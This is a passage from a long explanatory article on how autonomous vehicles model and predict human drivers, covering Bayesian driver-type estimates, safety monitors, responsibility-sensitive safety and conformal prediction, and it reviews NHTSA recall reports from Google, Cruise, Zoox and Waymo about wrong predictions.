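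After the driver slows twice, the vehicle's belief that the driver will yield is 0.95. With the correct figure of 0.5, each slowing would multiply the odds by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 instead of 3.5, and the belief would be about 0.75. The vehicle merges because it calculates an expected cost of 5, compared with 10 for waiting, but the true expected cost of merging is 25.

The probing policy as a whole also does worse than always waiting, and by a wider margin than in the earlier case, where such drivers slowed for 40% of probes. In 10% of encounters the vehicle merges ahead of a driver who doesn't yield, which adds 10 to the average cost, and in 61% it waits, which adds 6. The policy's average cost is therefore about 16, compared with 10 for always waiting.

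The error grows as the vehicle watches for longer. If a driver who won't yield slows in ten seconds out of twenty, the vehicle's estimated probability that they will yield rises to 0.96, while the correct model would put it at 0.21. This happens because the software has only two driver types, and someone who slows half the time fits the yielding type better than the other.

A single merge would not reveal the error, because the wrong model predicts two slowings in a row 31% of the time and they actually happen 39% of the time. A company could find the error by checking the model's calibration over thousands of merges, but the vehicle on the ramp needs some protection before then. Sunberg and Kochenderfer advise starting with a wide range of driving styles, which helps only if the real driver's style falls within that range.

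### Estimating how well the model fits

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that estimates how reliable its model of a person is while it watches them. The estimate uses β from the Boltzmann rule, which normally describes how reliably someone picks the better action. The paper instead treats a low β as a sign that the model explains this person badly, for whatever reason. For example, someone who walks around a puddle is behaving sensibly, but their path seems irrational if the robot hasn't detected the puddle.

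The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule after every observed action. Actions that the model scores highly shift probability toward high values of β and keep the forecast narrow, while other actions shift it toward low values and spread the forecast over more places. The robot also gives older evidence less weight, because a model can fit someone well for a while and then stop fitting.

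On the ramp, suppose the software gives even odds to β = 1, the original model, and β = 0, under which both types slow half the time and their motion reveals nothing about which type they are. After two slowings, the overall probability it assigns to the driver yielding is 0.79 instead of 0.95, so the vehicle waits. It is more careful because the software allowed from the start for its model being useless, not because the slowings count against the model. They fit β = 1 slightly better than β = 0. The drawback is that the vehicle now needs five slowings in a row before it merges, and most ramps don't allow that much time.

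Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated four-rotor drone that had to cross the same room. The planner rejected any point on a path where the estimated chance of collision was above 1%. The researchers compared estimating the confidence in the human model, β, with fixing it at a very low value (0.05) or a high one (10).

In the first test, people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, and all three versions kept similar distances from them. In the second, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map. The version that estimated its confidence almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its destination sooner than the two fixed versions, which came closer to the person. In the third test, people walked on to a goal the robot didn't know about. Distances were again similar, but estimating confidence saved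 several seconds.

These results are encouraging for a drone that flies at up to 0.25 metres per second. They are weaker evidence about cars, because a replayed person can't react and the method already assumes that people don't. The planner also approximates the risk of a whole path by the risk at its most dangerous point. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) continues this line of work with faster computation.

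### Planning for everything a driver could do

Other methods protect the vehicle without estimating the driver's type. A forward reachable set contains every place another car could physically reach by a given time. If a driver at 25 metres per second can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², the car could be anywhere in a 20-metre stretch of road after two seconds, and anywhere in a 77-metre stretch after four. A vehicle that stays out of the set is safe from attentive, distracted and hostile drivers if its sensors are accurate and the limits on acceleration are right. On a busy highway, though, the sets soon cover the whole lane and the vehicle can't merge.

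Engineers can shrink the set of places a car could go by assuming people obey some traffic rules. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) computes this set and then removes the motions that would break a no-passing rule. This gives the autonomous vehicle more room but does not protect it from a driver who overtakes illegally.

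A vehicle can keep an emergency manoeuvre ready, such as braking to a stop in its lane, and check only that manoeuvre, rather than its whole plan, against these worst-case sets. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each software component that proposes a plan to supply such a fail-safe path with it. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses a language model to choose manoeuvres, also computes a fail-safe path in parallel. It uses other drivers' most likely paths to account for interactions, and it uses reachable sets to ensure safety.

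*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains why this can work indefinitely. The vehicle starts with a checked fail-safe path and follows a new plan only if that plan leaves another fail-safe path available at the next step. If no new plan passes the check, the vehicle follows the fail-safe path it already has.

The fail-safe path still limits what the vehicle can do, and a comfortable one limits it more. Stopping from 25 metres per second takes about three seconds at 8 m/s², about six at 4 m/s², and more than twelve at 2 m/s². The reachable sets must cover the whole stop, so gentler emergency braking makes more plans fail the check. The 2018 paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

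### Overriding the planner

Shielding puts a separate monitor between the planner and the controls. The monitor takes over only when a collision is about to become unavoidable, so the planner can be as complicated as its designers like. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) identifies that point with a backward reachable set, which contains every situation from which the other driver could force a collision within two seconds, however well the vehicle responds. This set is usually less restrictive than a forward reachable set because it accounts for the vehicle's ability to swerve or brake.

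The calculation still assumes that the other driver is trying to crash. This poorly describes someone making room at a merge, and it causes the monitor to interrupt many merges that would have gone well. Tian and colleagues therefore let the monitor ignore actions that are very unlikely under a model of the driver.

In the model, a driver either follows, responding to the vehicle's plan, or leads, expecting the vehicle to respond. The software estimates the role and β together. While the driver behaves as the model predicts, the monitor guards against a narrow range of braking, acceleration and steering. When the driver stops fitting either role, β falls and the range widens until the monitor again guards against nearly everything.

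The table compares the two monitors in simulation. The override rate is the share of time the monitor was in control, and each figure is an average over 20 encounters. No collisions occurred in these tests.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case monitor | Roundabout, adaptive monitor | Highway, worst-case monitor | Highway, adaptive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
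| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted, does not react | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The last row matters most for safety because the adaptive monitor became almost as cautious as the worst-case one when its model was wrong. Tian and colleagues also tested a version that estimated the driver's role but always treated the model as reliable. It collided in 25% of encounters with a distracted driver at the roundabout. Another version estimated its confidence in the model but assumed that drivers ignore the vehicle. It had no collisions, but it overrode the planner about as often as the worst-case monitor because its model couldn't explain drivers who made room.

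With only 20 encounters per test, a monitor with no collisions could still have a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The distracted driver was also easy to recognise, because the simulation held that driver's controls constant. Tian and colleagues then replayed 200 encounters from real traffic. Even the least restrictive set their method could produce would have interrupted some human drivers, because people take risks that the monitor is designed to prevent or rely on cooperation that isn't guaranteed.

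### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, assumes more about people than a reachable set does. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes its central assumption as an agreed "common sense" that other road users should follow and that the vehicle can plan around. For two cars in one lane, RSS turns this into a minimum gap:

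d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

Here vᵣ is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's. The rear driver may accelerate at a rate of up to a during a reaction time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes no harder than B. If both drivers keep to these limits and the gap is at least d, the cars don't collide.

Once the vehicle merges from the ramp, the human is the rear driver. Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The vehicle then needs a gap of 58 metres behind it, more than the 49 metres that the timid driver described earlier wants. If engineers assume that the driver will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls to 30 metres. RSS doesn't require an estimate of the driver's style, but how readily the vehicle can merge depends heavily on what its engineers expect of a reasonable driver.

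A driver looking at a phone may take much longer than half a second to react. The rule would then place responsibility on that driver, but it wouldn't prevent the collision. The 2022 paper describes a similar idea called legal safety, in which engineers check the vehicle's plans only against road users who obey the law. This is meant to keep the vehicle from being liable for a crash, but it does less to protect passengers.

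### Prediction sets with a promised coverage

Conformal prediction measures how wrong a predictor usually is, and it works with a predictor of any quality. Engineers collect past forecasts, measure the error of each, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. With 99 errors and a target of 90%, they take the 90th smallest and draw a circle of that radius around each new forecast. The circle will contain the other car at least 90% of the time, provided the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means it comes from the same mix of situations. This holds even if the predictor's model of drivers is completely wrong, but the circles will then be large.

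*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested this on 49,787 trajectories from nuScenes, a set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. The predictor assumed that each car would keep its speed and direction, and the circle for six seconds ahead had a radius of 24 metres. It covered 90.1% of cars on average, which met the guarantee, but it was too large to be much use to a planner, though a better predictor would make it smaller.

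The guarantee also holds on average over all cases, not for each kind of driver. When the researchers calibrated on cars going straight and tested on cars that turned, coverage fell to 66.9%. To get it back above 90%, they needed a radius of about 31 metres and had to choose in advance how large a change to allow for. Moving from Boston to Singapore made almost no difference to the errors.

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, calibrate the smallest distance between the vehicle and anyone else along its chosen path, which is closer to what a planner needs. If the software usually overestimates this distance by no more than 1.43 metres, a plan with a predicted clearance of 2 metres is certified for 0.57 metres, while a plan with a predicted clearance of 1 metre gets no certificate.

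In a study of 300 driving sessions from nuPlan, this method certified 68.7% of plans as collision-free. When the software averaged over the worst of several predicted futures instead of using a single forecast, the correction shrank from 1.43 metres to 0.03 metres and the share certified rose to 87.3%. The certified distances held in 93.3% to 96.7% of cases, against a target of 90%. However, the study compared plans with recorded traffic, in which other drivers had reacted to the original car's path, not the path the software chose.

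### When drivers react to the safety margin

People's reactions to the vehicle can invalidate the margin's guarantee. A vehicle that leaves a wider margin drives differently, so people respond differently, and the prediction errors used to set the margin are no longer representative. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) simulated vehicles that cross paths and avoid each other. They compared calibrating once with recalibrating and retraining the predictor each time the vehicles' behaviour changed.

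| Test | Target for misses | Calibrated once | Recalibrated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, positions outside the set | 15% | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Two vehicles, successful trips | – | 90.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles, positions outside the set | 10% | 40.4% | 7.1% |
| Three vehicles, successful trips | – | 88.5% | 97.0% |

The same mistake made the vehicle too cautious in the test with two vehicles, where the prediction sets were so large that some trips ended in deadlock. It made the vehicle too confident in the test with three, all of which used prediction sets, and the sets missed the actual outcome four times as often as they should have. An engineer therefore can't rely on a little extra margin to correct for reactions. Repeating the calibration without retraining was less reliable, and with three vehicles the sets began to change again if the process ran for too long.

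Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin for the reaction itself:

new radius = measured radius + s × change in the vehicle's plan

The factor s is the most that a person's path can shift for each unit of change in the plan. In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the coverage of a set calibrated once fell from the 90% target to almost zero, because the predictor did not account for the pedestrian moving away from the car. The corrected set stayed at the target, with a final radius of 0.78 metres instead of 0.54.

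The correction depends on knowing s, which is again an assumption about how people behave. The researchers also ran 1,000 simulated encounters after every change of plan. A company could gather that many from a fleet, but a vehicle on a ramp meets each driver once. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) avoids waiting to collect encounters by simulating how people would respond to the robot's latest plan, so the sets are only as good as the simulation. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some other methods guarantee coverage only as a long-run average or after the repeated updates settle, so their guarantees don't apply to the merge in progress.

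### Late alarms and hard braking

A vehicle can also monitor its recent prediction errors for signs that it has met something unfamiliar. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) found that errors switch between low and high even in ordinary traffic, so a single large error isn't a reliable sign. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) therefore proposes a monitor that compares pairs of consecutive errors with the usual pattern and raises an alarm when the accumulated differences become large enough.

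The detector was tested on recorded paths shifted by about half a metre on average, which more than doubled the prediction errors. When set to catch 95% of the altered cases, it raised false alarms in 24% of ordinary highway cases, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense, unstructured traffic. The best older method had rates of 36%, 43% and 51%. If one highway case in 100 were unfamiliar, about 96% of the new detector's alarms would still be false, so a vehicle couldn't brake for every alarm.

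The alarm also comes late. In one set of tests, the average delay was 17 to 21 time steps, or about two seconds at ten measurements a second. The software can't measure the error of a four-second forecast until the four seconds are over. In the ramp example, if the driver slows in ten of the twenty seconds, the software that allows for β = 0 eventually puts the probability that its model doesn't fit at 90%, but by then the ramp has ended.

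By the time a monitor detects that the model of a driver has failed, braking may be the wrong response. Suppose the vehicle has already merged 15 metres ahead of the driver, with both cars at 25 metres per second, when the alarm sounds. If the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the driver hits it from behind about two seconds later, at a relative speed of 12 metres per second. If it brakes at 4 m/s² and the driver then brakes at 8 m/s², the gap never falls below 6 metres. Holding speed would be safer still if the road ahead is clear. The robotaxi company Cruise also issued a recall over hard braking.

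Engineers can reduce this danger by checking the fallback against traffic behind the vehicle as well as in front. To do this, they have to assume how quickly the driver behind will react, and distracted drivers, who are the most likely to set off the alarm, are also the least likely to brake in time.

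## What crashes and recalls show about wrong predictions

Wrong predictions about other road users have caused crashes on public roads. The most detailed accounts come from the recall reports that companies file with the regulator NHTSA. A robotaxi company usually owns every affected car, so a "recall" is a software update, which the company has often installed before filing the report. The reports usually describe what the software got wrong but not how it reached its prediction. None of the reports discussed here mentions an estimate of an individual driver's style.

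### A bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016, a Lexus that Google was testing in Mountain View, California, was about to turn right when it detected sandbags around a storm drain. It moved left within its wide lane to go around them and, at 2 mph (3 km/h), hit the side of a public bus going straight at 15 mph (24 km/h). Nobody was hurt. Chris Urmson, who led the project that later became Waymo, said the team had tracked the bus and thought it would slow down (Pritchard, 2016, *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*). The test driver thought so too and did not take control in time.

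Google then changed the software to account for buses being less likely to yield than other vehicles. Of the fixes described here, this one comes closest to correcting an estimate of driver style, although it applies to bus drivers as a group rather than to the individual driver the car met.

The merge example shows why such a correction matters. Suppose the software assumes that 92% of all vehicles yield, but only 70% of buses do. With penalties of 10 for waiting and 100 for a failed merge, it calculates an expected penalty of 8 for pulling out in front of a bus, so the car goes. The true expected penalty is 30. If the software starts from 70% instead, the car waits at first. With the earlier probabilities of slowing, the estimated chance that the bus will yield rises to 89% after it slows once and 97% after it slows again. The car can still go ahead of a considerate bus driver, but only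 after the bus has slowed twice.

The test driver's mistake suggests that the prediction was not foolish. People misjudge each other in the same way, and Google called the crash a classic example of the negotiation that is a normal part of driving.

### A speeding car in a turn lane

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, crashed while turning left across oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which Cruise wrote, describes an oncoming car travelling at about 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), where the limit was 25 (40 km/h), in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise's software predicted that the oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the intersection to avoid a head-on collision. The other driver left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the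 stopped Cruise car.

The software inferred the driver's intent from a traffic rule. This is usually sensible because most drivers in a turn lane do turn. But this driver was already speeding, and the speed was evidence against a turn, because a car going 40 miles per hour has to brake before taking a tight city corner.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of drivers in such a lane turn right. Of those who turn, 5% are still going this fast so close to the corner, compared with half of those who go straight. The lane alone gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a turn. The speed multiplies those odds by 0.05 / 0.5, which reduces them to 1.9 to 1, or a 66% probability of a turn. A turn is still more likely, but a planner should no longer stop in a place that is safe only if the driver turns.

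Cruise said the software chose between two risks and braked hard because that was less likely to cause a serious collision. The company stopped its cars from making such left turns and shrank the area they served. On 6 July it released an update that improved prediction, and determined that the new software would have taken a different path and avoided the crash. The recall covered 80 cars.

### A car that crept forward and stopped

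On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, which Amazon owns, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring nobody. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a software defect that arises when a car edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep going, and plan the robotaxi's path accordingly. By the time the mistake was clear, the robotaxi could not avoid a collision.

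Drivers leaving a driveway often creep forward to see whether anyone will make room, which is the human version of the probing described earlier. The Zoox software treated this movement as a commitment to go, although a driver who does it has not yet decided.

The phrase "inaccurately confident" also describes overconfidence, which is a separate fault from predicting the wrong outcome. Even if most creeping cars do pull out, a well-calibrated predictor would still assign a substantial probability to the car stopping. This matters because a path that would pass behind the car if it kept moving can lead straight into it if it stops. Given that probability, the planner could have chosen a path that was safe whether the car pulled out or stopped, as contingency planning requires.

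Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 miles per hour. Stopping distance is a likely reason, because it grows with the square of speed. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) and 25 metres from 45 (72 km/h). At 45 miles per hour, the car may not have time to correct a wrong prediction that it could correct at 30.

Zoox paused its driverless cars after the crash, then let them return to slower roads two days later. It had updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April. The recall report mentions a software update but does not specify whether Zoox made the predictor less confident, changed the planner or did both.

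### Road users who drop out of sight

An autonomous vehicle also has to predict the motion of road users its sensors can no longer detect. On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise describes the sequence in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, which at first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software kept predicting its motion as if the hidden front section were still moving forward and pulling the rear section with it, so the car braked too late.

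This was a tracking error. The back of the bus was in plain view and slowing, so tracking it required no information about the driver. The software gave too much weight to a forecast for something out of view and too little to its sensor measurements.

A forecast should become less certain as soon as measurements stop, as in the covariance formula given earlier. Cruise traced the fault to a software release from 12 January and updated 300 cars two days after the crash.

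Waymo later recalled 4,488 vehicles because they might stop for a police officer's hand signal but then fail to stay stopped, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that preceded the recall, in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. The recall covers vehicles running software released before 17 September 2026, and Waymo finished updating them on 6 November.

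The two accounts suggest that the car treated the instruction as over once it lost sight of the officer. If so, the error was the reverse of Cruise's. Software that used the same rule for keeping or discarding both forecasts and orders would get one of them wrong, because a forecast of motion goes out of date within seconds, while an order to stop remains in force until the officer changes it.

### School buses and misplaced courtesy

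The clearest error about intent in a Waymo filing concerns school buses. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed as required and then drove on too soon.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intended behaviour, it sometimes inferred that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the way.

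The manoeuvre was meant to be considerate, but the bus driver wanted everyone to stay where they were. A courtesy term has the same weakness, because it can reduce the inconvenience to another driver only if the software correctly infers what that driver wants.

Waymo's update stopped its software from prioritizing clearing the way when it should stay stopped for a school bus. A rule like this protects children even when the software misjudges the bus driver's intent, so the fix did not rely only on better prediction. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025, in a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 incidents, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

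Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes an NHTSA inquiry, opened on 9 November 2026, into whether the update had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The software may still be misreading buses in the same way, or it may be passing them for a reason the 2025 recall did not cover.

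### The police traffic break

In November 2026 a Waymo on Interstate 280 in the San Francisco area tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody overtakes, which clears the road ahead for a crew to remove debris or deal with an accident (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

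Waymo has not published what its software expected. The software may have failed to recognise the patrol cars as police, or it may have recognised them but had no way to represent what their drivers intended. If a planner's model includes only drivers who hold their lane, change lanes or yield, it would treat a patrol car that has just weaved to the far side of the road as a driver who has left a gap. This would be a case of model misspecification.

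Hogan was confused by a traffic break the first time too, but slowed down and stayed behind the police. A driver who doesn't understand what another is doing can still recognise that the situation is unusual and choose not to overtake.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, effective 11 November. The traffic break contributed to the order, but a department spokesperson told KQED that the grounds were repeated entries into active construction zones (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The week before the announcement, three Waymos drove into a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The company also restricted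 freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

### Construction zones and other errors about the road

Waymo's entries into construction zones mostly had little to do with predicting human behaviour. In spring 2026, six Waymos drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these entries to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Those hazards could include other drivers, so a prediction about a person may have played a part in some cases. But the remedy was better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for staying out of them and lower speeds where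 the software detects a possible one.

Waymo had installed that remedy on all 3,871 vehicles by 29 June 2026, but eight more cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo then released another update to reduce the problem, and that three more cars drove past cones into closed lanes within days. Waymo filed a second closed-lane recall on 19 November, along with its hand-signal recall. Nobody had crashed or been hurt in these closed-lane entries. As of 30 November, the company had no permanent fix and was keeping its cars off freeways.

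An earlier Waymo recall did involve a wrong prediction, but about physical motion rather than driver intent. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's wheels were turned, so it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo coming up from behind mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January.

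Inferring the tow truck driver's intentions would not have helped, because the pickup's path depended on its wheels and how it was attached. The second collision is more informative than the first because it shows how software can repeat a mistake. If one human driver misjudges a strange load, the next may well get it right, but two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. A fleet can therefore repeat an error, including one about a type of driver, until somebody updates the software or warns the other cars.

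Some recalls involve no other road user. Waymo filed one in May 2026 because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

### Braking for the car behind

Cruise's last recall in this group concerns drivers who come up quickly from behind. NHTSA began investigating in December 2022, after three reports that Cruise cars had braked hard in response to a driver approaching from behind and were then hit. All three cars had a human safety driver on board. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), Cruise gives three possible causes. The software might mispredict the path of the driver following closely, the sensors might lose precision because that driver was so near, or the car might react wrongly to an unrelated risk ahead.

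Only the first cause is a wrong prediction about a person. When the software predicts that the driver behind will swing out and cut in ahead, the car brakes to make room and avoid a crash. Braking also shortens the gap between them, so it causes a crash if the driver stays in lane.

How dangerous this is depends on the following driver's style. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard to a stop, they avoid a collision only if the time gap between them is at least as long as the rear driver's reaction time. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a driver who follows at 1.8 seconds, like the timid driver in the earlier table, stops in time, but an aggressive driver who follows at 1.0 seconds does not. Measuring how closely the car behind is following can therefore help an autonomous vehicle when it can choose between braking gently and braking hard.

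Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related, but did not divide them among the three causes. It disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and filed the recall, which covered 1,194 cars, to close the investigation. It had given the regulator data in which its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. The remedy was a series of updates to perception, prediction and planning, which Cruise had already made by May 2024.

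### Which errors involve a human type

| Case | Kind of error | What it has to do with intent or style |
|---|---|---|
| Google, bus, 2016 | Wrong assumption about a class of road user | Readiness to yield, for bus drivers as a group |
| Cruise, turn lane, 2022 | Traffic rule taken as proof of intent | Intent |
| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | Belief kept after evidence stopped | Nothing; a tracking error |
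| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | Wrong model of how an object moves | Nothing; a physics error |
| Cruise, close followers, 2024 | Mixed: prediction, sensing and false alarms | Intent, in some cases |
| Zoox, creeping car, 2025 | Early commitment to one future | Intent |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | Wrong intent, then given priority over a rule | Intent |
| Waymo, hand signals, 2026 | Instruction probably dropped when the officer was hidden | An instruction, not a style |
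| Waymo, traffic break, 2026 | Unknown; perhaps an intention missing from the model | Intent of the police |
| Waymo, closed lanes, 2026 | Failure to recognise or give priority to a closure | Little or nothing |

Only the Google case clearly involves a human type, meaning a lasting tendency, and that type was based on the vehicle rather than the driver's observed behavior. The turn-lane, creeping-car and school-bus cases concern intent. A better estimate of style might have helped a little with the speeding driver, whose speed was a sign that they might also ignore the lane marking. It would not have helped with the articulated bus or the towed pickup.

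Nobody has publicly blamed a style estimate for a crash in these cases. This is weak evidence about how often such estimates fail, because a company can report a wrong prediction without mentioning any style estimate behind it.

At the turn lane, the driveway and the storm drain, the vehicle took a position that was safe only if its prediction came true. This shared feature matters more for planning than the categories of error do. Each prediction was a reasonable guess, but a planner that had left room for the less likely outcome would probably have caused a short delay at worst.

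### How far to trust the reports

Companies write these reports about themselves, and the wording can be defensive. Cruise called its left-turn crash a unique situation, and Waymo called the towed-pickup case "exceptionally rare". A company's admission that its software predicted wrongly is fairly credible because it goes against the company's interest. Claims that an error is rare or that an update has fixed it need more evidence.

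Waymo's record gives reason to doubt that software updates fix these errors. Its cars continued to pass school buses after the 2025 update and to enter closed lanes after the updates of June and November 2026. Cruise and Zoox tested their fixes partly by replaying or simulating the crash, which can show that the new software would have avoided that crash but not how it would handle a driver who behaved slightly differently.

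The strongest evidence that such crashes are rare is Cruise's count of one in over 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. The underlying rate is hard to estimate from a single crash, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 22,000 to one in 4.9 million. The total also includes turns with no speeding car in a turn lane. If only one turn in 1,000 involved such a car, the software crashed once in about 124 encounters, which is a much less reassuring rate.

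Even one crash in 123,560 of these turns is too many for a large fleet to ignore. If Waymo crashed at Cruise's rate and each ride included two such turns, its September ride volume in California would mean almost six of these crashes a week. Waymo's real rate may be far lower.

The police report on the left-turn crash listed the other driver as the party most at fault, for speeding in a lane meant for turning. But Cruise concluded that its updated software would have avoided the crash, so the driver's behavior was to some degree predictable.

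Near misses hardly appear in these reports. Attentive drivers usually compensate for an autonomous vehicle's wrong prediction, and a crash happens only when the other driver doesn't. The school-bus and closed-lane filings do include events without crashes, but those were visible violations that police or cameras could record. If a vehicle misjudges a driver at a merge and that driver brakes, any record of it stays with the company.

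Excessive caution is even less visible. If a courteous driver opens a gap and the car keeps waiting, the car has also made a wrong prediction, but the result is a delay rather than a collision, and companies rarely file recalls over delays. Recalls therefore overrepresent predictions that were too optimistic, so engineers can't use them to judge whether the software as a whole overestimates or underestimates how cooperative other drivers are.

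NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are both examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, according to Claims Journal. Outside investigators can establish details that a short company filing might leave out, such as what the software expected the child to do.

### Crash rates and rear-end collisions

Despite these failures, Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. Around the time of the first school-bus recall, the company was citing the 91% figure mentioned earlier, along with 80% fewer crashes with any injury and 92% fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. If the 91% and the 95% measure the same thing, Waymo's crash rate has fallen from 9% of the human rate to 5%, or by almost half.

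These are Waymo's own comparisons, but the gap is large enough that modest problems with the human benchmark would not erase it. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from predicting people well. Robotaxis have no driver who might drink, text or fall asleep, and removing those causes of serious crashes could produce a large advantage even for a car that is mediocre at predicting other drivers.

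Serious-crash rates would also leave out most of the failures described above. The Google, Zoox and towed-pickup collisions injured nobody, and the school-bus and closed-lane incidents involved no collisions. A company's rate of wrong predictions could halve or double without much change in its rate of serious crashes. Counting how often other drivers brake hard, suggested earlier as a test of Waymo's more assertive style, would measure prediction more directly.

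Rear-end collisions have been common since the early tests. Google's cars had nearly a dozen collisions in and around Mountain View between spring 2014 and February 2016, and in most of them another driver hit the Google car from behind, according to Pritchard. The sample is small, and the cars drove slowly with a test driver on board, so it isn't a reliable estimate for today's services. Waymo's headline rates don't give the current share because they don't separate rear-end crashes from the rest.

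Even a reliable share would need careful reading, because a table of crash types doesn't separate rear-end collisions by cause. In September 2026, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in Atlanta when a driver moved into its lane and hit it from behind. A passenger in the Waymo reported a moderate injury, according to the company's crash report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The Waymo could hardly have done anything differently. The table would show the same type of collision when a car brakes for no reason the driver behind can see, as in the Cruise investigation, even though that driver made a reasonable prediction that turned out to be wrong. Counting the two separately would require the front car's braking record for the last few seconds before each impact.

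## What simulation studies can and cannot show

A simulator can log every near miss, which recall reports seldom record, and can repeat the same merge thousands of times without endangering anybody. Most tests of planners therefore take place in simulation. However, the drivers around the simulated vehicle are also software, and their behaviour largely determines which planner looks best.

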